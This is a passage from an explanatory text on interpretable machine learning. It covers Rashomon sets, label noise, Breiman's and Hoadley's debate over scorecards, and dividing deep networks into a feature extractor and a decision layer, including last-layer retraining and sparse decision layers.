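Here $\hat{L}$ is the average loss on the training data, and $\hat{f}$ is the model that minimizes it. The argument also uses a distance between models, which is small when two models give similar outputs.

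Semenova and colleagues assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$ of it, and that the loss is smooth, meaning that two models at distance $\delta$ differ in loss by at most $K\delta$ for some constant $K$. If the Rashomon set is large, it can hold many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each centred on a good complex model and containing every model within $\delta$ of it. Each ball contains a simple model by the first assumption, and that model is accurate because the ball lies inside the Rashomon set. So there are at least as many simple accurate models as balls.

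As an example with invented numbers, suppose the best loss is 0.20, the margin is 0.02, $K$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01. A complex model with a loss of 0.21 then has a simple neighbour with a loss of at most 0.22, which is within the margin. If four complex models have losses of at most 0.21 and are all more than 0.02 apart, there must be at least four different simple models within the margin.

The remaining assumptions are more routine: the loss has a maximum, the simple class lies inside the complex one, and the training cases are drawn independently from the population the model will face. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify for real datasets and algorithms. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard algorithms. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search for a simple model is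 more likely to succeed.

The argument depends mostly on the closeness assumption. In the invented example, applying that assumption to the best complex model alone guarantees a simple model with a loss of at most 0.21, however few other good models exist. Someone who believes in a trade-off would deny that there is a simple model so close to the best complex one, so the argument won't persuade them.

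The size of the set of good models matters more when simple models are sparsely scattered. Semenova and colleagues give an example in which the simple class is drawn at random from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are good, drawing 526 gives at least a 99% chance that their accuracy guarantee holds for the best simple model. If only 0.1% are good, the same chance requires drawing 5,156. They call the set-up artificial, and interpretable models are not a random draw from all models.

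Rudin and colleagues defend the closeness assumption by noting that shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones, and that any boosted forest is equivalent to one deeper tree. Approximation theory supports this in principle but gives weak guarantees. Semenova and colleagues list a result for models that divide the input space into $N$ fixed pieces and predict a constant in each. For smooth targets, the error is at most proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. Halving that limit takes 8 times as many pieces with three variables and over 8 million times as many with the 23 variables of the FICO data. Yet Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves that was about as accurate as the black boxes on those data. Real credit risk is evidently much simpler than the worst smooth function, which the theorem could not have guaranteed.

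### Why noise helps simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that many real tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets because their outcomes are noisy. For example, two people can leave prison with identical records, and one finds a job while the other commits another crime. No model that uses only the records can predict both outcomes correctly.

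Label noise most directly narrows the gap in error between complex and simple models. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 14%, and random noise then flips a quarter of the labels. The complex model is now wrong on 30% and the simple one on 32%, so the gap has halved. If the Rashomon set includes every model within two points of the best, the simple model now belongs to it. In experiments on twelve datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels at random, and the number of decision trees in the set rose on average.

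Their main argument also includes how the analyst responds to noise. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. For a model that is wrong on 10% of cases, flipping a fifth of the labels raises the variance of its loss from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance allows a larger gap between performance on the training data and on new cases. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, and switches to a simpler class of models. On four datasets, the tree depth that cross-validation selected fell as the researchers added noise. The researchers also found, for trees and linear models on 19 datasets, that good models make up a larger share of simpler classes. The analyst may therefore find an even simpler model that works.

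The large share of good models among shallow trees means only that many shallow trees perform nearly as well as the best shallow tree. The evidence that shallow trees can compete with deeper ones comes from the cross-validation. Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments, without tight mathematical bounds.

The source of the noise also matters. If the outcome itself is random, as with future crimes, no model can recover the accuracy lost to noise, and a simple model gives up little. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the complex model in the example is still four points more accurate on the true labels, but appears only two points more accurate when tested on the faulty ones. A hospital that cares about the true diagnosis would be wrong to treat that two-point gap as a near tie. In the terms of Dziugaite and colleagues,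 overfitting to noise is estimation error, so its effect shrinks as the amount of data grows.

### Copying one model and replacing it

The noise argument applies to fitting the data, but not to imitating an already chosen model, which is what many post hoc explanations do. Rudin and colleagues point out that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. The predictions of a finished black box are labels of this kind, since the same input always gets the same answer.

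Suppose a black box and a simple model each misjudge 270 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 200 of those mistakes are shared. Each model is then wrong about 70 applicants whom the other gets right, so they disagree on 140. The simple model is as accurate as the black box, and a bank could use it instead, even though it fails to reproduce 14% of the black box's decisions. To reproduce more of them, it would have to copy the black box's arbitrary choices, including its mistakes, and that usually takes more complexity. So if a team tries to distil a black box into a few rules and the rules imitate it poorly, the team has learned little about whether a few rules could have predicted the outcomes as well as the black box did.

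### Breiman's dilemma and Hoadley's scorecards

Breiman knew that many good models exist, but he did not conclude that some of them must be simple. He described an "Occam dilemma": "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

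He based the grades partly on a comparison of forests with single trees on ten datasets. Five of them show the range.

| Dataset | Error of forest | Error of single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Satellite data | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |

The pattern roughly agrees with the noise argument. The tree is about ten points less accurate than the forest on letters and digits, where a careful reader could identify nearly every example. The gap is one point on diabetes, where even the forest is wrong about a quarter of the time. The glass data don't fit the argument, since both models make many errors and the gap is still large.

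In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin replies that Breiman had a narrow idea of simplicity. He compared black boxes with linear models and with trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm he helped to invent. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Additive models and modern optimised trees are more accurate and still fit on a sheet of paper. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that an optimised tree would close the eleven-point gap on handwritten digits.

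Bruce Hoadley objected from practical experience in a comment printed with Breiman's article. At Fair Isaac he built a scorecard, essentially an additive model, from 36 candidate variables. Every version with 27 or more of them performed the same on the test sample. He kept the smallest of these, which had 162 weights, and could not improve it by adding interactions. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had trained on the same data. Hoadley also proposed a "Ping-Pong theorem", which says that if his company showed Breiman its best result, Breiman could beat it with a random forest, and if Breiman then shared his, the company could beat that with an interpretable scorecard. The theorem is a joke about effort and competition and has no proof. Breiman answered that the company's algorithm was an exception.

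Hoadley did not claim that his scorecard would work on every dataset, and the two men could both have been right about the data they knew. Credit outcomes are noisy, and Hoadley's company put a lot of work into the variables before fitting the scorecard. In his simplified account, the raw data are 24 numbers per customer, the monthly bills and payments of the past year. The company's engineers turned numbers like these into thousands of candidate variables, such as how often a customer was more than two months behind in the last six months, and kept the useful ones. Hoadley called the scorecard "a sophisticated neural net", with these variables as its hidden units.

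### Images and text

Rudin concedes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems with little noise, such as computer vision and language. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't depend on chance, so noise doesn't narrow the gap between a good model and a mediocre one.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a further reason to expect interpretability to reduce accuracy when noise is low. If the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the class's estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of cases, which is faster than the square-root rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full class starts with an error of 0.00 + 0.04 and an interpretable class with 0.02 + 0.01. With four times the data, the full class's error could fall to 0.01, while the interpretable class, still following the square-root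 rule, would be at 0.025. Low noise therefore removes much of the advantage that small classes have on small samples.

Low noise alone doesn't produce a trade-off, because a simple model can be perfect if a simple rule generates the labels. Rudin and colleagues cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise, on which they say almost any machine-learning method performs well because the classes lie far apart. But Breiman's single decision tree misclassified 17% of a similar set of digits, so their claim may not hold for the most interpretable methods.

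Noise doesn't guarantee a simple solution either. Chatbots learn by predicting the next word of a text, which the preceding words seldom determine. This is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, yet enormous networks are far better at it than simple models. There is so much training text that estimation error matters less, and the patterns are so intricate that a simple class of models has a high approximation error. How noisy a problem is gives a useful first guess about whether an interpretable model will be nearly as accurate as a complex one, but it is a poor substitute for considering the two error terms.

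For photographs, the more serious difficulty is the closeness assumption. A late payment means roughly the same thing in every loan application, but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing, because moving a dog slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values without changing the label. An additive model with one curve per pixel can't represent "dog" wherever the dog appears, and there is no reason to think that a good network has such a model nearby. The guarantee for piecewise-constant models is also useless here, because with 150,528 input variables, halving the error limit would take $2^{150{,}528}$ times as many pieces.

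All of this concerns interpretable models that work directly on pixels. The subset of models that Dziugaite and colleagues call interpretable depends on the inputs, and Hoadley's scorecard might have done badly on 24 raw monthly numbers instead of hand-written variables. Nobody knows how to write equally useful variables for photographs by hand, but a simple model might be able to use the features a deep network learns instead.

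## Can a deep network be divided into a feature extractor and a decision layer?

In a deep network that classifies photographs, the earlier layers (the feature extractor) turn pixels into learned features, and the last layer (the decision layer) is a simple linear model that weights those features and adds them up. This division is mathematically exact, but it helps people understand the network only if they can study or change one part while leaving the other alone. Experiments show that they can do this with the decision layer, and that doing so sometimes reveals where a network's mistakes come from. However, most of the opacity remains in the feature extractor, and the boundary between the two parts is partly a matter of choice.

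### The formula and a worked example

The division can be written in one line:

$$\text{logits} = W\phi(x) + b$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as a photograph. The feature extractor $\phi$ (phi) is every layer up to and including the last hidden one, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of learned features it computes. $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per learned feature, and $b$ holds one constant per class. The result is one logit per class. ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier with about 25 million parameters, has 2,048 learned features in its last hidden layer. With 1,000 classes, $W$ contains about two million weights, or 8% of the network's parameters.

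Suppose a much smaller network has three learned features and two classes, A and B, and $b$ is zero.

| Learned feature | Value | Weight for A | Weight for B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The logit for A is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0, and the logit for B is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. A wins by 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. Each entry in the last column is A's weight minus B's, multiplied by the value of the learned feature, and the three entries add up to the 0.7 margin. If feature 2 had been 1.0 instead of 0.5, its contribution would have been −1.6, and B would have won by 0.1.

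This breakdown avoids Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations because it consists of the numbers the network adds up to produce its output, so it can't conflict with that output. It resembles Hoadley's credit scorecard, except that training, not engineers, produced the variables. But it doesn't explain why feature 2 has the value 0.5 or what that feature responds to. In ResNet-50 the breakdown would also have 2,048 terms, too many to read unless researchers make the decision layer sparse.

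### What simple classifiers can read from each layer

One way to study the extractor separately is to stop the calculation partway through the network and see how well a simple classifier does with the numbers available at that point.

In *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), Montavon, Braun and Müller examined networks that recognise handwritten digits. They passed 10,000 digits that the networks had not trained on through one layer, then two, and so on. At each stage they fitted a model of limited complexity that predicts a digit's label from the labels of similar digits. In fully trained networks, this model made fewer errors the deeper the layer. The networks were evidently simplifying the problem layer by layer, rather than only at the end.

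The kind of network mattered, however. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, told digits apart mostly in its last layers. So did a network that had first learned from unlabelled images. A plain network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before, started telling digits apart in its first layer. Montavon and colleagues also trained the networks to detect rotated or flipped digits, then tested whether the resulting features helped to recognise digits. The features helped in the first two kinds of network. In the plain network, each layer made the features less useful, and they ended up worse than those of a network with random weights. Certain designs therefore encourage a general-purpose extractor followed by a specialised last stage, but not every deep network has this structure.

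Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used an even simpler classifier, the linear probe. If $h_k$ is the list of learned features at layer $k$, the probe at that layer is

$$\text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The probe has the same form as the network's own decision layer, and training it leaves the network unchanged. On ResNet-50, the probe's error was 99% on the raw photograph, 88% after three blocks of layers, 51% after thirteen and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell or held steady at every block but one. Some of the early failure comes from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio averaged each set of features over the whole picture, which would leave only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, for the probe on the raw photograph.

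The error falls even though no layer can add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked. It falls because the extractor puts information already present into a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code. A person could use only the picture to recognise the lion in time to run away.

If the extractor does that job well, other classifiers should be able to use its output too. In *Examining the Use of Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, Notley and Magdon-Ismail (2018) removed the last layer from seven small network designs and trained two older kinds of classifier on the features: a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases. Support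 vector machines using network features had the highest accuracy on four of five datasets, and nearest-neighbour classifiers using them had the highest on the fifth. On handwritten digits, the gain over the complete network was only about a hundredth of a percentage point. On a difficult set of silhouettes, where the networks did poorly, their features hardly helped the other classifiers, since replacing the decision layer can't make up for an extractor that has failed to learn.

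These experiments show what a classifier could read from the features, which may differ from what the network's own decision layer uses.

### Retraining only the decision layer

That difference matters when a network relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the correct answer. Waterbirds, a standard test, places photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so a network can do well by using only the background. Researchers therefore divide the images into four groups by bird and background and report accuracy on the group where the network is least accurate.

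A network may do badly on waterbirds photographed over land because its extractor fails to represent the bird or because its decision layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that on the Waterbirds dataset the fault was mostly in the decision layer. They trained one network on data in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background usually outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a combined image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

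To fix this, they froze the extractor, threw away the decision layer and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. They tried this on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" are a misleading clue. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of religion, race or gender correlate with the label.

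| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading clue usually gives the right answer. Another method, which trains the whole network to do well on every group, reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 88.9% in CelebA. Changing only the last layer worked about as well and took a small fraction of the computation.

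Retraining the decision layer fails when the extractor has not learned the necessary features. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, even a new decision layer could not reliably tell cars from trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues also studied photograph classifiers' tendency to rely on texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the reliance on texture evidently comes from the extractor. Retraining the decision layer can therefore help locate a problem even when it does little to correct it, because any improvement must come from features the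 extractor had already learned.

Later work has narrowed down why the method works. Other researchers had reported that retraining helped even on data that were not balanced by group, which suggested that two-stage training might have some benefit of its own. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining did not improve on ordinary training when the new data had the same mix of groups as the original training set. The gains came mainly from a better mix. This doesn't undermine the diagnosis, since the frozen features still had to contain what the new decision layer needed, but someone has to know or guess which groups to balance.

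### The same function with different learned features

A mathematical objection to the division is that the function a network computes doesn't determine its learned features. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, meaning a way of mixing the features that can be undone. Then

$$W\phi(x) = (WA^{-1})(A\phi(x))$$

The right-hand side describes a network with different features and a different decision layer that gives the same logits for every possible input.

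In the worked example, suppose the transformation $A$ replaces feature 1 with the sum of features 1 and 2, so the features become (2.5, 0.5, 1.0). To compensate, the weights become (1.0, −1.4, 0.2) for A and (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) for B. The logits are still 2.0 and 1.3, but A's lead of 0.7 now splits into 1.75, −1.15 and 0.1 instead of 1.4, −0.8 and 0.1. Both breakdowns are exact, but they give different values for how much feature 2 counted against A.

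The usual reply is that a trained network is more than the function it computes. It has particular units, the nonlinear rule acts on each of them separately, and the sum of features 1 and 2 is not one of them. A breakdown into the actual units is therefore a true description of that network, though another network might compute the same function with different units. But this reply gives no reason to think that individual units correspond to anything a person would recognise.

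The choice of features also affects the result when someone trains a new decision layer, because training normally includes a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. If a feature's values are ten times as large, a weight one tenth the size has the same effect and incurs one hundredth of the penalty. Penalised training therefore favours directions in which the features vary a lot. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by whitening the features, which means mixing and rescaling them until they are uncorrelated and all vary equally. Whitening before training the decision layer raised accuracy on the worst group by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

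Whitening is essentially a choice of $A$. It leaves the same decision rules available but changes which one training produces. So a researcher who reports that a decision layer relies on the background should also report how they scaled the features, because part of that reliance may come from the scaling.

### Where to put the boundary

The formula also allows a division that explains nothing about the network, in which the logits themselves are treated as the learned features. The extractor is then the entire network, and the decision layer only picks the largest logit. Any classifier can be written this way, however opaque it is, so a simple last step is no evidence that people can understand the network.

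The division is worth making only if it lets people do something useful, and the retraining experiments show that the last hidden layer is a more useful place to divide the network than the logits. In a two-class problem like Waterbirds, the logits amount to one useful number, the difference between the two class scores. A new decision layer trained on that number could do little more than move the cut-off. It could not give the bird more weight and the background less, because the old decision layer has already added their contributions together. The last hidden layer keeps them separate enough for a new decision layer to reweight them.

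Most of the objection still holds. In ResNet-50, the extractor contains over 90% of the parameters and all the nonlinear steps. A person who understands every weight in $W$ still doesn't know how the network computes $\phi(x)$ from the pixels.

The last hidden layer isn't always the best place to divide a network into a feature extractor and a decision layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested trained networks on data that differed from the training data, such as digits whose colours no longer matched their labels. It compared linear classifiers on the last hidden layer with linear classifiers on earlier layers, all trained on examples of the new data. For ResNets, the classifier on the best earlier layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate on the coloured digits and 6.3 points more accurate on the group with the lowest accuracy in a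 set of celebrity faces. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

Uselis and Oh compared the best of several earlier layers with the single last layer, which gives the earlier layers some advantage, but too little to explain a gap of 16.8 points. The later layers of those ResNets had apparently discarded information that was useful under the new conditions, or made it harder to extract. Alain and Bengio's results also suggest that there is no sharp boundary between feature extraction and the decision. The error of their probes fell gradually through the network, with no sudden drop.

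### Parts trained to fit each other

Training normally adjusts the extractor and the decision layer together, so each may come to depend on peculiarities of the other. If so, studying them separately could be misleading.

Sato, Liu and colleagues, in *Does End-to-End Trained Deep Model Always Perform Better ...?*, tested whether networks need this mutual fit to be accurate. They trained an extractor with a long series of weak decision layers, each fitted to a small random batch of images (100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes). Because the decision layer kept changing, the extractor could not adapt to any one of them. They then froze the extractor and trained a final decision layer on its features.

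| Dataset | Error, trained together | Error, trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.10% | 2.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.99% | 17.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.05% | 36.71% |

Adjusting both parts together afterwards brought no further improvement. The separately trained networks had two extra layers and trained for three times as long, which makes the comparison a little uneven, although Sato and colleagues say that adding layers or training longer had not helped the jointly trained networks. The gains were small, and so were the images. The experiment shows that a network can be accurate on these tasks without its parts having adapted to each other, but it can't show how strongly the parts of an ordinary network depend on each other.

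A more specific form of mutual fit is called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes it in networks whose training continues after they classify every training example correctly. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) states its four parts in terms of the extractor and the decision layer:

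- The learned features of all training examples in a class converge on the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- Each class's row of weights in the decision layer lines up with that class's average.
- The network assigns each example to the class with the nearest average.

*Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) adds that the pattern appears when the training classes are balanced.

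If the collapse were complete, every training photograph of a husky would produce the same features, whether the dog was asleep or running through snow, so the features would encode only the class. With ten classes, the class averages would span only nine dimensions, even if the layer had 2,048 units. The last hidden layer would then be little more than a re-encoding of the logits, and training would have produced the trivial division.

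Ordinary networks seem to stop well short of neural collapse. Hill and colleagues looked for the first part of it on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and it did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. They also cite earlier work which found that the collapse affects training examples but not new ones. The success of last-layer retraining also suggests that the features have not fully collapsed, since a new decision layer can't recover a distinction that the features have lost.

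However, training the two parts separately does not prevent collapse. When Sato and colleagues plotted the features from their separately trained extractor, each class formed a sharp peak, whereas the classes were much more spread out in the jointly trained networks. Their method removes the dependence between the two parts, but the extractor may keep less information about anything other than the class. This could make its features less useful to researchers who want to inspect them or reuse them for another purpose.

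### Finer divisions

Because most of the difficulty lies in the extractor, some researchers have tried to divide networks into more parts, each with a known job. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach Towards Understanding Deep Networks*, Fu, Breininger and colleagues (2019) did this for the task of marking blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They started with a 111,536-parameter U-Net, a widely used type of network that labels every pixel in an image.

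The alternative was the Frangi filter, a formula from 1998 that detects tubes. At each pixel, the filter measures how sharply the brightness curves in two perpendicular directions, $\lambda_1$ (the weaker curvature) and $\lambda_2$ (the stronger). Across a blood vessel the brightness curves sharply, while along it there is hardly any change. For dark tubes, the filter computes

$$V = e^{-R^2/2\beta^2}\left(1 - e^{-S^2/2c^2}\right), \quad R = \frac{|\lambda_1|}{|\lambda_2|}, \quad S = \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2}$$

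The first factor is high for tubes and low for round blobs. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is 0.98 when $R$ is 0.1 and 0.14 when $R$ is 1. The second factor is close to zero where the image is flat. Fu and colleagues used a version of the formula called Frangi-Net, which keeps the same steps but adjusts the parameters during training.

Frangi-Net alone had an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.974 for the U-Net. To find the weak point, the researchers put a U-Net in front of Frangi-Net to clean up the image, and the combination matched the U-Net alone. So the vessel formula was adequate, and the weak point was the image preparation. They then replaced this U-Net with a trainable guided filter, a known method for removing noise while keeping edges sharp. The new pipeline had 9,575 parameters and an AUC of 0.972. *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* (2019) reports that the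 difference from the U-Net's 0.974 is not statistically significant.

The trained guided filter brought out small vessels and erased slow changes in brightness across the background, although its name suggests that it would only remove noise. Fu and colleagues could see this because the first module outputs an image. A module's name is therefore only a hypothesis about what it does after training, but dividing a network into modules makes that hypothesis easy to check.

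The result is a good counterexample to the idea that accuracy on images always requires a large opaque network. But it comes from one task with a test set of 20 photographs, and the task suits the method unusually well because people had already written down a formula for what a vessel looks like, which no one has done for a husky. The experiment also replaced the U-Net without explaining it, so it is still unknown how the U-Net finds vessels.

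A network can also be divided by the kind of question each part answers. Bi (2026), in *Decomposing A Neural Learner*, trains one small network to make predictions and another to estimate how far the input can predict the outcome at all. The combined probability of an outcome $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = w(x)\,p_1(y \mid x) + (1 - w(x))\,p_0(y)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the reliability score from the second network, $p_1$ is the first network's prediction, and $p_0$ is a fixed guess that ignores the input. Suppose the first network gives an outcome a probability of 0.9, the reliability score is 0.3, and the fixed guess is 0.6. The combined probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.27 + 0.42 = 0.69. A user who sees all three numbers can tell that most of the 0.69 comes from the fixed guess.

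Dividing the network barely changed accuracy. On simulated data, the combined model was right 62% of the time and an ordinary network 61%. Both were right 44% of the time when predicting which way the share price of the bank JPMorgan Chase would move. The reliability score may add little on a hard problem like this one, since the prediction network exceeded the overall 44% only on cases with a reliability of at least 0.9.

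Both of Bi's networks are as opaque as any other, so a user learns when to trust a prediction but not how the network made it. The reliability score is also ambiguous in the same way as learned features, because a combined probability of 0.69 could equally come from a prediction of 0.69 with a reliability of 1. Bi acknowledges that the model may not have a unique solution and that training does not guarantee an accurate reliability score. The method also requires continuous input variables, and Bi tested it only on networks with one hidden layer of 64 units.

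## What happens when the decision layer is made sparse?

A sparse decision layer uses only a few learned features for each class, so a person can list everything that counts for or against a prediction. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers have cut the number of features per class from 2,048 to between 20 and 30 and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. Cutting it to five lowers accuracy by 18 points if they leave the feature extractor unchanged, but by only one or two if they retrain the extractor to suit the new layer. The short lists have helped people find faults in networks. But they don't show how the network computes the features, and the best evidence that people can understand the features of an image classifier comes from a less accurate kind of network.

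### Fitting the sparse layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, introduced the method, which keeps the trained extractor and replaces the dense decision layer with a sparse one fitted to the same learned features. They wanted to help a network's designers find unexpected behaviour, much as a programmer debugs software, rather than to explain everything the network does.

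The obvious way to get a sparse layer is to delete the smallest weights from the dense one. Wong and colleagues fitted new weights instead, because statisticians already have reliable methods for finding good sparse linear models. They used one called the elastic net. For a numerical outcome, it chooses the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\beta_0$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\beta_0 + x_i^{\top}\beta - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j \beta_j^2 + \alpha\sum_j |\beta_j|\right]$$

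$x_i$ is the list of learned features for training example $i$, rescaled so that each feature has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The first part of the formula penalises errors and the second part penalises weights. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of weight penalty. Classification replaces squared error with a different measure of error but keeps the same weight penalty.

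The penalty on absolute values makes the layer sparse. Suppose two uncorrelated features would have weights of 0.30 and 0.05 without any penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and only the absolute penalty, each weight moves 0.1 closer to zero and stops if it gets there, so the weights become 0.20 and exactly 0. With only the squared penalty, each weight shrinks by the same proportion, to about 0.27 and 0.045, and neither ever reaches zero. The squared penalty is still useful when several features are nearly copies of one another, because it makes them enter the model together. With the absolute penalty alone, the model might include just one, selected arbitrarily.

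Nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ is best, so Wong and colleagues fitted a series of layers, known as a regularization path. They started with a $\lambda$ so large that every weight was zero, then lowered it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. As $\lambda$ falls, features enter the layer one after another, and their order roughly ranks their usefulness. Computing this path used to be impractical for deep networks. On a small problem with 50,000 images, standard software took almost 13 hours and the researchers' solver took 33 minutes. Their solver computed the full path for ImageNet in about six hours on one graphics card.

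To pick one layer from the path, they set aside a tenth of the training data for validation and chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was no more than 5% below the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. Because the rule deliberately trades accuracy for sparsity, a loss of a few points may result only from the threshold, and a less sparse layer on the same path might have lost less.

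### How much accuracy is lost

Wong and colleagues tested photograph classifiers and versions of the language network BERT that classify short texts. The toxicity and insult tests contain equal numbers of comments with and without the trait in question, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 74.03% | 72.24% |
| ImageNet (a wider network) | 77.07% | 73.48% |
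| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.30% | 77.40% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 91.51% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 82.47% |
| Insults | 72.72% | 77.14% |

The ImageNet result is the most striking because the sparse layer ignores about 99% of the features for any given class. The result is much worse for Places-10, which has ten kinds of scene, such as ski slopes and laundromats. Accuracy there fell by 5.9 points, slightly more than the selection rule allows on the validation data. The largest drop was in a second toxicity classifier, whose accuracy at detecting threats fell from 77.5% to 69.0%.

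The sparse layer detected insults better than the dense one, which can happen when sparsity reduces estimation error more than it increases approximation error.

### Why the largest dense weights are a poor summary

A simpler alternative is to keep the dense layer and read only its largest weights. Lenders do something similar when they give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Wong and colleagues tested whether such a summary would be accurate. They measured the model's accuracy with only the ten largest weights for each class (five for text), then again with only those weights removed.

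| Task | Layer | All weights | Largest only | Largest removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Film reviews | dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Film reviews | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Places-10 | dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Places-10 | sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

When classifying film reviews, the dense layer does little better than chance using only its five largest weights, and removing them barely changes its accuracy. A summary based on those five features would therefore be misleading, because they explain almost nothing about how the network classifies reviews. In the sparse layer, by contrast, classification depends entirely on the five largest weights.

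On Places-10, the features with the ten largest weights in the dense layer are enough for full accuracy, but the network does nearly as well without them. The same information evidently occurs in many features, and the dense layer uses all of them, so the top ten describe only one way to make the decision.

This test concerns only how many features matter. A layer could pass it with five features that no one can make sense of.

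### Can people predict the network from its features?

Wong and colleagues used feature visualization to see whether the features in an image classifier mean anything to people. The method starts from a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels to make the value of one learned feature as large as possible. Pictures made from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so the researchers took the visualizations in their main text from adversarially trained networks, which learn from images subtly altered to fool them. These networks' features tend to look more like recognisable objects and textures.

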